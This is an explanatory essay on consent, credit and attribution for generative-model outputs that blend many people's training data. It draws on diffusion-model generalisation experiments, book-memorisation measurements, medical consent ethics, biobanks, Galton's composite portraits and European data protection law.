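# Consent and credit for AI outputs that blend many people's data

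## How a generative model combines many people's data

Generative models are computer programs that produce new images, speech, music or text after training on large collections of existing examples. These examples are photographs, recordings, novels, forum posts and other material that people made or appear in. A model's output sometimes reproduces one example, but far more often it draws on many and matches none, which makes it hard to say whose permission the developer needed and who should get credit or money.

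Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained a neural network on 100,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. The network turns random noise into a small greyscale portrait of a person who doesn't exist. The portrait looks like a photograph but resembles none of the 100,000 used in training.

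Now suppose that one of the celebrities comes across this portrait. She is a contributor, meaning a person whose photograph, recording, writing or other data is in a model's training set. She might ask three questions:

- Was my data used?
- How much did it matter to the model as a whole?
- How did it shape this particular output?

Three questions need different evidence: whether a woman's photograph was in the training data, how much it changed the model, and whether it influenced a particular generated portrait. An honest list of training files answers the first. The list doesn't show how different the model would be without her photograph, and even a good estimate of that wouldn't show whether the portrait's jawline owes anything to hers. The portrait is a blended output, which means it draws on many contributors and copies none of them recognisably. If the network had reproduced her photograph,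 wholly or nearly, that would be a memorised output, and all three questions would be much easier to answer.

### Training and generation

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The CelebA network has 7.6 million of them. In each step of training, the network processes some examples from the training set, and a program measures the error in the results. The program then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly on its own. Finally, it adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

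Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed each adjustment from 512 photographs and went through the whole training set 1,000 times. With 100,000 photographs that comes to roughly 195,000 adjustments. Any one photograph takes part in a thousand of them, each time averaged with 511 others. At no point does a photograph get parameters of its own. There wouldn't be much room for that anyway: the 100,000 portraits, at 80 by 80 pixels, hold 640 million brightness values, about 84 for every parameter. (That ratio is only suggestive, since pictures compress well.)

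What this network learns to do is remove noise. It is a diffusion model, the type that, with its close relatives, dominates image generation. Training goes like this:

1. Take a training photograph and add random noise to every pixel. The strength of the noise, *s*, varies from barely visible to overwhelming.
2. Feed the noisy picture into the network, which outputs a guess at the clean one.
3. Compare the guess with the original photograph, square the differences pixel by pixel, compute the gradient and adjust the parameters.

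The program doesn't need a photograph to generate a picture. It starts from pure noise, which the network treats as if it were a picture with noise added, and the network predicts the clean picture. The program moves the noise one per cent of the way towards that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and runs the network again. Early predictions settle the coarse layout, and later ones fill in detail.

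Particular features can appear quite suddenly while an image is being generated. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, stopped one run at many points and checked how often the picture would end up as a horse. The chance rose steeply between about steps 650 and 500, counting down to zero. They also found that the same training picture can push towards the final image early in the process and away from it later. So a training picture may influence the layout of an output differently from its details.

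### The ideal denoiser, and why it copies

For a finite training set one can write down the best possible denoiser exactly, without training anything. Training penalises squared error, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. If the only possible answers are the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then the best guess for a noisy picture $y$ is

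$$D(y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i \, e^{-|y - x_i|^2 / 2s^2}}{\sum_i e^{-|y - x_i|^2 / 2s^2}}$$

where $|y - x_i|$ is the distance between the noisy picture and training image $i$, taken over all pixels. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) this goes by the name of empirical optimal denoiser. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use the same expression with rescaled images, and they read the weights as the relative importance of each training image at that moment of the process.

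Three "images" of a single pixel are enough to see how it behaves. Let their values be 0, 4 and 10, and let the noisy input be 3. At *s* = 2 the three exponentials are 0.3247, 0.8825 and 0.0022, which add up to 1.2093, and the best guess is (4 × 0.8825 + 10 × 0.0022) / 1.2093, or about 2.94. Here is the same calculation at three noise strengths:

| Noise strength *s* | Weight of 0 | Weight of 4 | Weight of 10 | Best guess |
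|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 36% | 29% | 4.32 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.2% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.00001% | 99.99999% | practically 0 | 4.00 |

Under heavy noise, every training image contributes substantially to the guess. At *s* = 2, the result is a blend whose value matches no training image. At *s* = 0.5, it is a copy of the training image with value 4, off by less than a millionth.

Generation always finishes at low noise, which is the bottom row. A network that reached the true minimum of its training error would therefore pass through blends but always end on one of its training images. Real networks miss that minimum, and *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) attributes the ability to produce anything new to "not perfectly minimizing the empirical loss". A bigger training set wouldn't stop the exact formula from copying either. According to *An exact information theory of generalization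 phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), the amount of data it needs to avoid copying grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a thumbnail portrait has thousands of those.

Researchers are still investigating why networks miss the optimum in such a useful way. The same work lists six families of explanation, and *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) gives an overlapping list. The explanation most relevant to contributors concerns patches. Image networks tend to compute each pixel mainly from its neighbourhood and to treat a patch the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The best denoiser under those two restrictions, which Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work by Kamb and Ganguli, is again a weighted average, but over small patches from anywhere in any training image. The corner of a mouth can then come mostly from a few photographs and the hairline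 from a few others.

A modest training set can cover the possible small patches of a picture, although no training set can cover all the possible pictures. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) gives the arithmetic for pixels that take a fixed number of values. For instance, a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 2 to the power of 1,024 possible versions, while a patch of 3 by 3 has only 512.

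In the experiments in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), image models first got better at denoising new pictures and only later began to copy their training data. The training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, so a model trained on a large set doesn't start copying if training ends soon enough. Whether an output is blended or memorised therefore also depends partly on when the developer stops training, which contributors have no say in.

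Kadkhodaie and colleagues favour an explanation that makes credit harder to divide. They found that their network denoises a face by keeping wave-like patterns that run along the contours and across the smooth regions, and suppressing the rest. It does this even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would work better. When they scrambled the pixels of all the faces in the same way, which preserves the information but destroys the contours, the network denoised much worse. Some of what makes the generated portrait look like a photograph therefore comes from the network's design rather than from anyone's picture.

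### Two networks with no photographs in common

In the central experiment of the same work, Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the particular photographs matter. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, drew two sets with no photograph in common, and trained the same kind of network on each. Starting from the same noise, they then generated a face with each network. They repeated this with sets of different sizes, from one photograph to 100,000.

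With 1 to 100 photographs per set, each network produced a near-exact copy of something in its own training set, so the two networks' faces were unrelated. At 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training photograph, with distortions in some regions. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it resembled no photograph in either set. Measurements confirmed that as the sets grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to their nearest training photographs. A network trained on 100,000 photographs denoised unfamiliar faces as well as those in its training set.

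The result also held for pictures of bedrooms and for a second, smaller type of network. At an intermediate stage in the bedroom series, networks trained on 100 pictures produced bedrooms pieced together from recognisable patches of several of those pictures.

This is strong evidence that a generated face need not be a touched-up version of somebody's photograph. The experimenters replaced every photograph at once and the face stayed nearly the same, so it is unlikely that any single photograph was necessary. The photographs still mattered, because without a set of that size the network copies the ones it was trained on, and without any photographs there is no network. Most of the difficulty about consent and credit arises because the 100,000 photographs were needed together, even though each one was probably dispensable.

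The two networks don't always agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one pair of runs that starts from the same noise, diverges about halfway and produces two different faces. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with two other training methods and got similar results, but found that the networks differed in the last, low-noise part of the process. At the smallest noise level they tried, the directions in which the networks corrected the same picture had a similarity of only 0.55, where 1 would be complete agreement. So the fine detail depends to some degree on which photographs each network was trained on, although the outputs still looked alike and the difference would only show up in measurements.

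The more serious limit is that the experiment split the data by photograph, not by person. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities, or about twenty each, and two sets of 100,000 use nearly all of them. Under a random split, the chance that all twenty of someone's photographs would land in the same set is about one in half a million, so nearly everyone would be in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that the face doesn't depend on particular photographs, but it can't show whether the face depends on particular people. Removing any one picture of our celebrity from the training set would change little. Experiments that remove all of one person's data and generate the image again directly test whether removing all twenty would matter.

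In a later experiment, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 images from FFHQ, a different collection of faces, at 32 by 32 pixels. Given the same noise, the networks again produced similar faces, which were more similar to each other than to the nearest training image. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, point out that FFHQ, unlike CelebA, has a single image per identity. If that labelling is right, the two sets had no people in common either. But identity gets lost at 32 by 32 pixels, so it would be good to repeat the experiment at a size where people are recognisable.

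Wang and colleagues also offer a good explanation for the agreement. A simple linear formula, using only the average image of each set and the way its pixels vary together, predicted much of what the networks generated. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and pattern of variation, so they lead to almost the same outputs. To check this, they split the images so that these statistics differed between the two halves, and the networks then agreed much less.

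For contributors, that last result matters at least as much as the agreement. One person hardly shifts the average of 30,000 faces, but a group of people who share a visible trait can. If they all left, the generated faces would change. A group can therefore have a measurable influence on a blended output even when each member has almost none.

### Resemblance as evidence

A contributor who can't see the training files will probably start by assuming that their picture was used if a generated face looks like them. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) seemed to support this reasoning by showing face images from six synthetic datasets next to very similar training photographs.

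Some of those pairs are hard to explain away, but similarity scores are an unreliable way to count such cases. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran several face-recognition programs on synthetic datasets whose training data they knew. One program, EdgeFace, matched 99.1 per cent of the faces in a dataset called CemiFace to somebody in CelebA, even though CemiFace was made without CelebA. Another program, IResNet18, found matches for 0.4 per cent of the same faces. The researchers call these false matches "phantom leakage". They occur because a large enough group of people includes a lookalike for everyone.

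To correct for this, they measure the distance between each synthetic face and its nearest real person, and ask whether it is smaller than the distance between real people and their nearest lookalikes. By this measure, three of the nine datasets they examined, including CemiFace, leak identities. They find that most synthetic images draw on several identities rather than one. This fits the experiments on split training sets, and their test counts people instead of photographs. It also weakens an individual contributor's claim to an image, because a strong likeness may only mean that she has a common sort of face.

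### A voice that belongs to no speaker

Synthetic speech blends its contributors in a more orderly way. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, reported that a speech model could talk in the voice of a speaker who had never existed if one fed it random numbers in place of a description of a real voice. Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021), in *Speaker Generation*, turned this into a deliberate method:

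1. Train one network on the recordings of all speakers. Each speaker gets a list of numbers, typically 64, 128 or 256 of them, that stands for the voice. All other parameters are shared. Training adjusts both until the network, given a speaker's list and a text, produces something close to that speaker's recordings.
2. Treat each list as a point in space. Fit a smooth distribution to the points, which describes where human voices are common and where they are rare.
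3. Draw a new point at random from that distribution.
4. Give the new point and a text to the network, which produces speech in the corresponding voice.

Unlike in the face network, contributors here have some parameters of their own, but the new voice uses none of them directly. Its point comes from the distribution, to which every speaker contributed a little, and the shared part of the network, which all the recordings shaped, produces the sound.

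Stanton and colleagues checked whether the generated voices were unusually close to real ones. Using 1,230 speakers from a public collection, they found that the median distance from a generated voice to the nearest training speaker was 0.41 on their scale, the same as the median distance from a training speaker to the nearest other training speaker. A typical generated voice is therefore about as distinct from the real speakers as they are from each other. Because these figures are medians, however, some generated voices could still be very close to a particular speaker's.

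*An Attribute Interpolation Method in Speech Synthesis by Model Merging* (2024) describes random sampling and a simpler method, which takes the lists of two real speakers and goes part of the way from one to the other. One can then name the two people whose voices were mixed, but the network that turns the mixture into sound still depends on everyone else in its training data.

Current systems let the user describe a voice in words. *VoTSpeech* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on about 1,500 hours of Chinese recordings, paired with descriptions of how the speakers sound. Given a new description, the model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into numbers that represent a matching voice, much as a diffusion model turns noise into a face. *TTSonic* (2026) works similarly and can produce several different voices for one description. A request for a tired older man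 with a low voice can therefore produce different voices, none of which comes with a list of source speakers.

### One sentence, many texts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its parameters and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training uses gradients, as with images, but the error measures how low a probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text.

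In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) describe how a model learns probabilistic relationships across the training set as a whole. How much a particular text shapes an output can vary from word to word. In the sentence "The ferry to Orkney leaves from Scrabster," practically every English text in the training set helped the model learn to put a verb after "the ferry to Orkney," but a small number of timetables and travel pages probably contributed most to "Scrabster" following "from." The people who produced those pages contributed far more to that word than to the rest of the sentence, and the model keeps no record of their contribution.

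### Memorised outputs

Models memorize some training texts instead of only learning general relationships from them. Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 language models whose parameters are public. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by file sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

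Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least one in a thousand. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a novel from 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data. No passage came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

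On average little comes out. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3. But that average hides enormous differences. The same model had memorised practically all of *1984*, and from the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the researchers got it to produce a near-perfect copy of the entire book. The table gives the share of two novels that lies in passages which a model reproduces with a probability of at least one in a hundred:

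| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had both books in their training data. One of them memorised *Harry Potter*, while another, as far as this test can tell, blended it almost completely with other text. Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another. Repetition very likely plays a part, since passages of a famous book appear all over the web. Repetition also means that extraction can show the words were in the training set, but not always whose copy they came from. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced some Bible verses and a passage from a Barack Obama speech that appear in one of the Books3 titles, presumably because its training data included them from other sources.

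The three questions are fairly easy to answer for a heavily memorised author, because the text was in the training set, the model stores it, and the output reproduces it. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim* and is a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta, is in the more common position. His book was in the training data, as *Harry Potter* was, but every model in the study reproduced less than 0.4 per cent of it. The contents of Books3 show that his book was included, which he could hardly have learned from the models' outputs.

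## What consent to a blended output would have to cover

Suppose a developer had asked our celebrity before training whether her photographs could help train a face generator, and she had said yes. It isn't obvious that her consent would also cover the portraits the model produces. That depends on what makes consent valid, and most of the careful thinking about this comes from medicine.

### The conditions of valid consent

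Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) counts consent as valid when it releases someone from a duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's valid consent lifts that duty for one operation. People consent to an action under a particular description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to any other kind of touching.

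Doctors didn't always think they needed permission. The Hippocratic Oath advised them to "conceal most things from the patient". The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, declared the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential", and since the 1970s bioethicists have worked out in detail what valid consent requires. European lawmakers put similar requirements into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Medicine and data protection law together supply five conditions:

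- The person has the capacity to decide. Small children don't, and Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, points out that children appear in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training image generators.
- The person has the relevant information. Doctors once told patients whatever doctors customarily told them. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely given up that standard, because patients should decide what is relevant to them.
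- The decision is voluntary. In 2019 the German competition authority found that Facebook had abused its market power, because people who wanted an account had to accept tracking on other websites and apps too.
- The consent is specific. Under the GDPR it covers one purpose, and a company with several purposes needs agreement to each.
- The person can withdraw. Participants can leave a medical study at any point, and the GDPR gives people the same right over their data.

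Consent is only one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, so a developer may rely on another and not ask contributors at all. If it does ask, their consent must meet these conditions.

### Agreeing to outputs that nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can agree to training but can't meaningfully agree to the outputs that training makes possible. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their argument has three parts:

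1. Consent covers only what a person could understand and foresee when she gave it. Nobody can foresee what a generative model will produce with the help of her data, so her consent can't cover the outputs. They call this the scope problem.
2. Consent is meaningful only if she can take it back. Once a model has learned from her data, nobody can fully remove the effect, and outputs already in circulation may help to train further models. This is the temporality problem.
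3. Consent is supposed to protect a person's power to run her own life. By agreeing to training she helps to build systems that may later restrict that power. This is the autonomy trap.

Nobody, including the developer, can foresee the outputs. But the scope problem also assumes that people can consent only to what they can foresee, which is doubtful. In an example from Dougherty, Taylor asks Cameron, "I'd like to surprise you by doing something to you unannounced. May I?", and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented to the surprise without knowing what it will be. One plausible explanation is that Cameron has agreed to a class of actions, roughly the things that people do to surprise each other. Punches aren't in that class, so Cameron can fairly complain if Taylor throws one.

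Unknown dangers don't necessarily invalidate consent. Dougherty compares a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, after disclosing every risk then known, with one who does so in 2000 without mentioning the radioactivity. Only the later patient can say that the researcher's silence invalidated the consent. By the same reasoning, a developer is at fault if it already plans to sell its model to advertisers and doesn't tell the contributors, but not if it fails to predict what people will do with the model in five years.

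Pistilli and Trevelin's main example is a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks, after which the model trained on the recordings could deliver hate speech in the same voice. This use of the word "consent" seems too sweeping to me. The actor never agreed to hate speech, so whoever generates it has broken the agreement, but the agreement about audiobooks was still valid.

Consent must still cover a class with limits, which is the part of the scope problem that remains. Cameron and Taylor share a rough idea of what a surprise is, but people have no comparable shared idea of "training AI models", since a general-purpose model can write a eulogy, an advertisement or a phishing email. Someone who put holiday photographs online in 2010 had no idea of the class.

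Blending also changes what people have reason to ask before they consent. Most of Pistilli and Trevelin's alarming cases involve imitation, where people hear a recognisable actor say things the actor never said. Nobody recognises a celebrity whose photos contributed to a blended portrait, so she has less reason to ask what she will appear to be doing and more reason to ask what she is helping to make. A developer can answer that by naming the purposes of the outputs, without predicting individual pictures.

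Surgery makes the temporality problem look weaker. Patients can validly consent to having their prostate removed, even though the removal is permanent. In one of Dougherty's cases, a doctor wrongs a patient having this operation by failing to mention that it would leave him sterile. Permanence is compatible with consent as long as the person knows about it. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent also doesn't make unlawful what a company lawfully did beforehand. A contributor could therefore agree to have her data used in a model from which it can never be fully removed, and keep the right to stay out of the next one. How much of it unlearning could remove is a technical question. Each new model is a natural occasion to ask for consent again, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that companies building on someone else's model often have no access to the original dataset, so they don't know whom to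 ask.

The autonomy trap restricts a person's later choices, but so does every mortgage, and mortgages are not invalid for that reason. Pistilli and Trevelin's best illustration is the American retailer Target, which worked out from shopping habits which customers were pregnant and sent advertisements for baby products to a teenager whose father didn't yet know she was pregnant. She certainly lost some control over her life, but her own consent had little to do with it. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) explains that Target's analysts studied the purchases of women who had joined its baby shower registry, found what set them apart, and looked for the same pattern among everyone else. Target needed the teenager's purchases to apply the rule to her, but it had learned the rule from other people.

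By this argument, much of what now passes for consent is invalid, especially when someone accepted terms of service years ago that included a line about AI training. People could still validly agree to a limited class of outputs if they knew that they couldn't fully undo the agreement.

### Broad consent, and what a developer would have to be like

Biobanks already rely on broad consent, in which people agree to a class of uses, under continuing oversight, instead of to each use. They store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. UK Biobank, for example, asked about half a million volunteers to agree to health-related research in general. Researchers apply for access project by project, and volunteers can leave. Recital 33 of the GDPR also lets people consent to whole areas of scientific research, provided the research keeps to recognised ethical standards.

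A biobank donor knows no more about a study in 2040 than the celebrity knows about next week's portraits. If the donor's consent is valid, the celebrity's can't be invalid just because she doesn't know the details.

The reply is good, but it depends heavily on oversight. A donor can reasonably leave the details open because somebody else will review them. Barocas and Nissenbaum stress that a medical consent form comes at the end of a long process. Before the patient sees it, expert reviewers have asked whether the study is worth its risks, and there are some things no researcher may ask of anyone. They complain that almost any practice involving personal data becomes permissible once people have clicked to agree.

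For the analogy to hold, a model developer would have to limit the uses that consent covers. "Health research" excludes most uses of data. A speech company could similarly promise that its voices will read books and public announcements, but never political messages. It would also need a body outside its control that reviews new uses and can refuse them.

The terms of consent would also have to remain enforceable after a model is released, which is probably the hardest requirement. A biobank can cut off a research group that breaks the rules, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers. But if the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies, and contributors would in effect be agreeing to whatever strangers choose to do with them.

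Finally, the developer would have to know who its contributors are, so that it can tell them about new uses and let them leave before it trains the next model. A company that scraped its photographs from the web doesn't meet this requirement, and it never asked for consent in the first place.

Biobank volunteers also give their samples for a public benefit, while the revenue from a commercial voice goes mainly to the company. I think this difference affects the fairness of the arrangement more than the validity of the consent, because a well-informed actor can validly agree to a purely commercial project for a fee. The agreements between SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ come fairly close to the biobank model. The contributors are known, they can opt in or out, and they have some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin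 think it is unclear how well this protects them.

### When one refusal changes nothing

Suppose the celebrity refuses, and the developer trains the model only on other people's photographs. The model still produces nearly the same portraits, as we would expect from the experiments with separate training sets. One might conclude that there was no point in asking for her consent.

Barocas and Nissenbaum described an older form of this difficulty as the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people disclose something about themselves, companies can infer the same thing about others who share their visible traits. The closer the willing people come to a representative sample, the less anyone else gains by refusing. Barocas and Nissenbaum were concerned with what a company could learn about a person who refused. A company producing a blended output may learn nothing about her, but it doesn't need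 her data to produce it.

Whether her consent still matters depends on which of two things she wanted from it. Consent can be permission to use something of mine, such as a photograph or a recording. It can also be control over the result, meaning a say in whether the portrait exists and what people do with it. (Salvaggio draws a different line between similar words: for him consent is about knowing what one is being asked for, and control is the power to refuse.)

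Using something can require permission even if the result would have been the same without it. A hiker who crosses a field after the owner has said no can't justify it by saying another field would have led to the same village. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar idea in medicine, that if people own their bodies, even a safe and beneficial touch requires their permission.

A developer could argue that training on a public photograph is too slight an intrusion to need permission. In the encyclopedia entry's examples, a doctor who examines a patient's testicles without consent commits a serious wrong, while one who looks across the desk at a mole on the patient's cheek may commit none. The developer can say that training is like looking, which any visitor to the website does. But the developer also copies the photograph, runs the copy through training many times and sells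 access to the product, which visitors don't do. Reasonable people disagree about whether training is more like touching or looking, and the small influence of one photograph doesn't settle it.

The small effect of her photographs on the model is a poor argument for ignoring her refusal. If the model would be just as good without them, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving them out, apart from the effort of finding them. The same argument also applies equally to every contributor. A developer could tell each of the 10,000 celebrities that the others suffice, and end up with a dataset to which nobody had agreed. Salvaggio criticises this kind of reasoning in the claim that AI involves so much data "that nobody's data matters at all".

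Replaceability does, however, deprive individuals of control. The celebrity can't prevent the portrait by keeping her own photographs out of the model. She would need a veto over a model built from other people's photographs, and those people may have agreed gladly. Giving everyone such a veto works only in small groups. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of objecting, a group of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of unanimity, but a group of 10,000 has a chance of only about one in 22,000. If anyone is to control a large model, it therefore has to be groups, acting through unions, assemblies or some other collective arrangement.

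### People who contributed nothing

An output can affect people whose data was never in the training set. A generated face may resemble a real person's simply because there are so many faces. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and OpenAI replied that a different actress had recorded it. If so, the actress who was recorded had given permission, and there was no recording of Johansson for her to withhold.

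Consent is of little use here because the developer has used nothing that belongs to the lookalike. The developer also couldn't ask everyone who might one day resemble an output. And if resemblance alone gave people a veto, Johansson could stop the other actress from selling her own voice. The lookalike can reasonably demand protection from particular harms, such as advertisements that trade on her reputation or a false accusation based on a generated picture. Those claims are the same whether or not the developer ever had her data.

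### Galton's composite portraits

Blended portraits are much older than neural networks, and we can see exactly what went into the old ones. The English scientist Francis Galton, who later founded the eugenics movement, presented his composite portraits to the Anthropological Institute in London in 1878. He pricked two pinholes in each photograph so that they would all hang on the same pins with the eyes aligned, then photographed them one after another on a single plate. If an ordinary copy needed an exposure of eighty seconds and he had eight portraits, he exposed each for ten seconds. Shared features came out dark and sharp, while individual ones left little trace. Galton wrote in *Composite Portraits* that the result "represents no man in particular", although anyone would have taken it for a real person.

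The men in the first set had been convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. Sir Edmund Du Cane, who ran the prisons, lent Galton the photographs because he wanted to know whether criminals had typical features. Burbridge's *Francis Galton Family Composite* (2013) traces the photographs to inmates of Pentonville and Millbank. The Wellcome Collection's *Composite Photographs*, a file of Millbank prisoners among Galton's papers, contains 1,275 digital images. Burbridge also repeats a report from the period that four officers held a prisoner down to be photographed, though this prisoner may not have been in Galton's set. An 1871 Act, reprinted in the Irish Statute Book as *Register and photographing of criminals*, made it a disciplinary offence for prisoners to refuse to obey the rules on photography. The Act exempted convict prisons, which probably included Pentonville and Millbank,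 so it is unclear what authority the photographers there had.

Galton asked different people for permission depending on whom he wanted to photograph. For convicts, he dealt with Du Cane. Galton and Mahomed's tuberculosis study, *An inquiry into the physiognomy of phthisis* (1881), used portraits of 442 hospital patients, and Galton's memoirs mention the permission of the authorities at Guy's Hospital. For families of his own class, he wrote a circular. According to Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he offered them a print of their composite in return for portraits. Burbridge quotes terms that let Galton publish the composites freely but required specific permission to publish any portrait or name.

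For 1882, that is a remarkably good consent form for a blended output. It states the purpose, limits the class of outputs and treats recognisable pictures separately. Its weakness is that it went to amateur photographers, who may not have asked the relatives they photographed. When portraits ran short, Galton bought pictures of families from commercial studios and cut out the faces.

The convicts' complaint is about permission, and the anonymity of the composite doesn't resolve it, because whatever happened to them in front of the camera happened before Galton blended the photographs. It would also have been hard to give them control over the composite, even if Galton had wanted to, since he proposed to trust a composite only if different batches of sitters produced substantially the same picture. A composite that met this test would not depend on any particular sitter.

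Blending did not reliably keep people unrecognisable in Galton's composite portraits. When an engraver copied a composite of three men for the printed paper, his version looked exactly like one of them, whom he had never seen. A family that had allowed Galton to publish only composites might have found a relative's portrait in a journal. Consent to blended outputs should therefore cover what happens if an output looks like a particular person.

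In *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps*, a chapter of his memoirs, Galton (1909) says that people disliked being blended into a portrait even with their own brothers and sisters, and he calls this a "rather silly feeling". It looks less silly as a wish for control, because people can care about what others make from their faces even if nobody will recognise them in the result.

The worst effects threatened people who weren't in the pictures. Du Cane told the 1878 meeting that if criminals did share certain features, the remedy might be to take people with those features in hand very early in life. A few years later, the scholar Joseph Jacobs had boys at the Jews' Free School in London photographed, with the headmaster's help, and Galton blended the portraits. Jacobs wrote in *On the Racial Characteristics of Modern Jews* that one composite reminded him of several boys he knew, although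 it didn't closely resemble any of the five who went into it. He inferred from such pictures that Jews had hardly mixed with other peoples since their dispersion. This didn't follow, because almost any two faces of similar proportions blend well, as Galton had already found. The Nazi eugenicist Hans Günther later exploited the work. Even if all the boys and their parents had given fully informed consent, they couldn't have consented for everyone else the composites were supposed to portray.

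### One objector among fifty speakers

A modern case looks simpler. A company makes a synthetic voice by averaging the lists of numbers that stand for fifty speakers' voices, and one of the fifty objects. Call the average $m$ and her list $x$. Without her, the average becomes

$$m' = \frac{50m - x}{49}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m' - m = \frac{m - x}{49}$$

Removing one speaker's list of numbers from the average moves the blended voice away from hers by about two per cent of the distance between them, which listeners would hardly notice. If she never gave permission, the company should leave her out, which takes almost no work. But her recordings also helped train the network that turns the numbers into sound, so the company would have to retrain the network without her to respect her refusal completely. It can avoid this problem by asking for permission before training.

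Suppose instead that she had agreed, and objects when she hears the voice in a party's election advertisement. If the agreement excluded politics, the company has broken it, even though she contributed only two per cent of the voice. If it didn't, she can keep her recordings out of future models, but she can't stop the company using a voice that also draws on forty-nine other people. With only fifty speakers, the company could have promised each a veto over new uses, and she might well have insisted on one before she signed.

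### A group's way of writing

Pistilli and Trevelin worry that chatbots trained on the discussion site Reddit may reproduce the distinctive styles of its most active members. If readers can recognize the member, this is close to imitation, and the member has the same complaint as the voice actor. The case is harder when a whole group shares the style.

A developer could train a model to write good stories in Shetland dialect using the work of forty local authors, all of whom understood the purpose and agreed. The developer would have every permission it needs. If a forty-first author refused, the stories would be no different. The developer would not need to ask the thousands of other speakers whose work it didn't use, yet publishers may want fewer stories from Shetlanders as a result, or a comedian may use the model to mock how they talk.

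The forty authors could permit the use of their stories, but they had no right to license the dialect, which they learned from parents and neighbours, many of whom never published a word. If anyone is entitled to a say over what a machine does with the dialect, it is the speakers as a group. Someone would first have to decide who counts as a speaker and who may consent on behalf of the others.

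## Individual permission: opting in, opting out and withdrawing

Several people can have a say over a single portrait of our celebrity. The face is hers, but a photographer or picture agency usually owns the copyright, and somebody else owns the website that displays the portrait. A developer that wants to train on the portrait may ask any of them, or nobody. Even if the developer gets a clear answer, the celebrity's permission can still get lost when somebody records it, when the training set is filtered, when the developer trains and releases the model, or if she later changes her mind.

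### Whom the law tells developers to ask

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law covers the celebrity's interest in the portrait. As of late 2026, it doesn't generally require consent for training. A developer needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on another, called legitimate interests. It lets a company use data without consent if the company has a legitimate purpose and needs the data for it, and if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's. Those people can object later, so in practice this works as an opt-out.

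After a public consultation, the ICO, which enforces data protection law in the UK, warned that developers may struggle to show that their interests prevail, as the test requires. People rarely know that somebody has scraped their data, and they can't object if they don't know. The ICO also expects developers to prove that they need to scrape, since some publishers collect data directly from people and license it openly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, likewise accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can suffice for training, depending on the circumstances.

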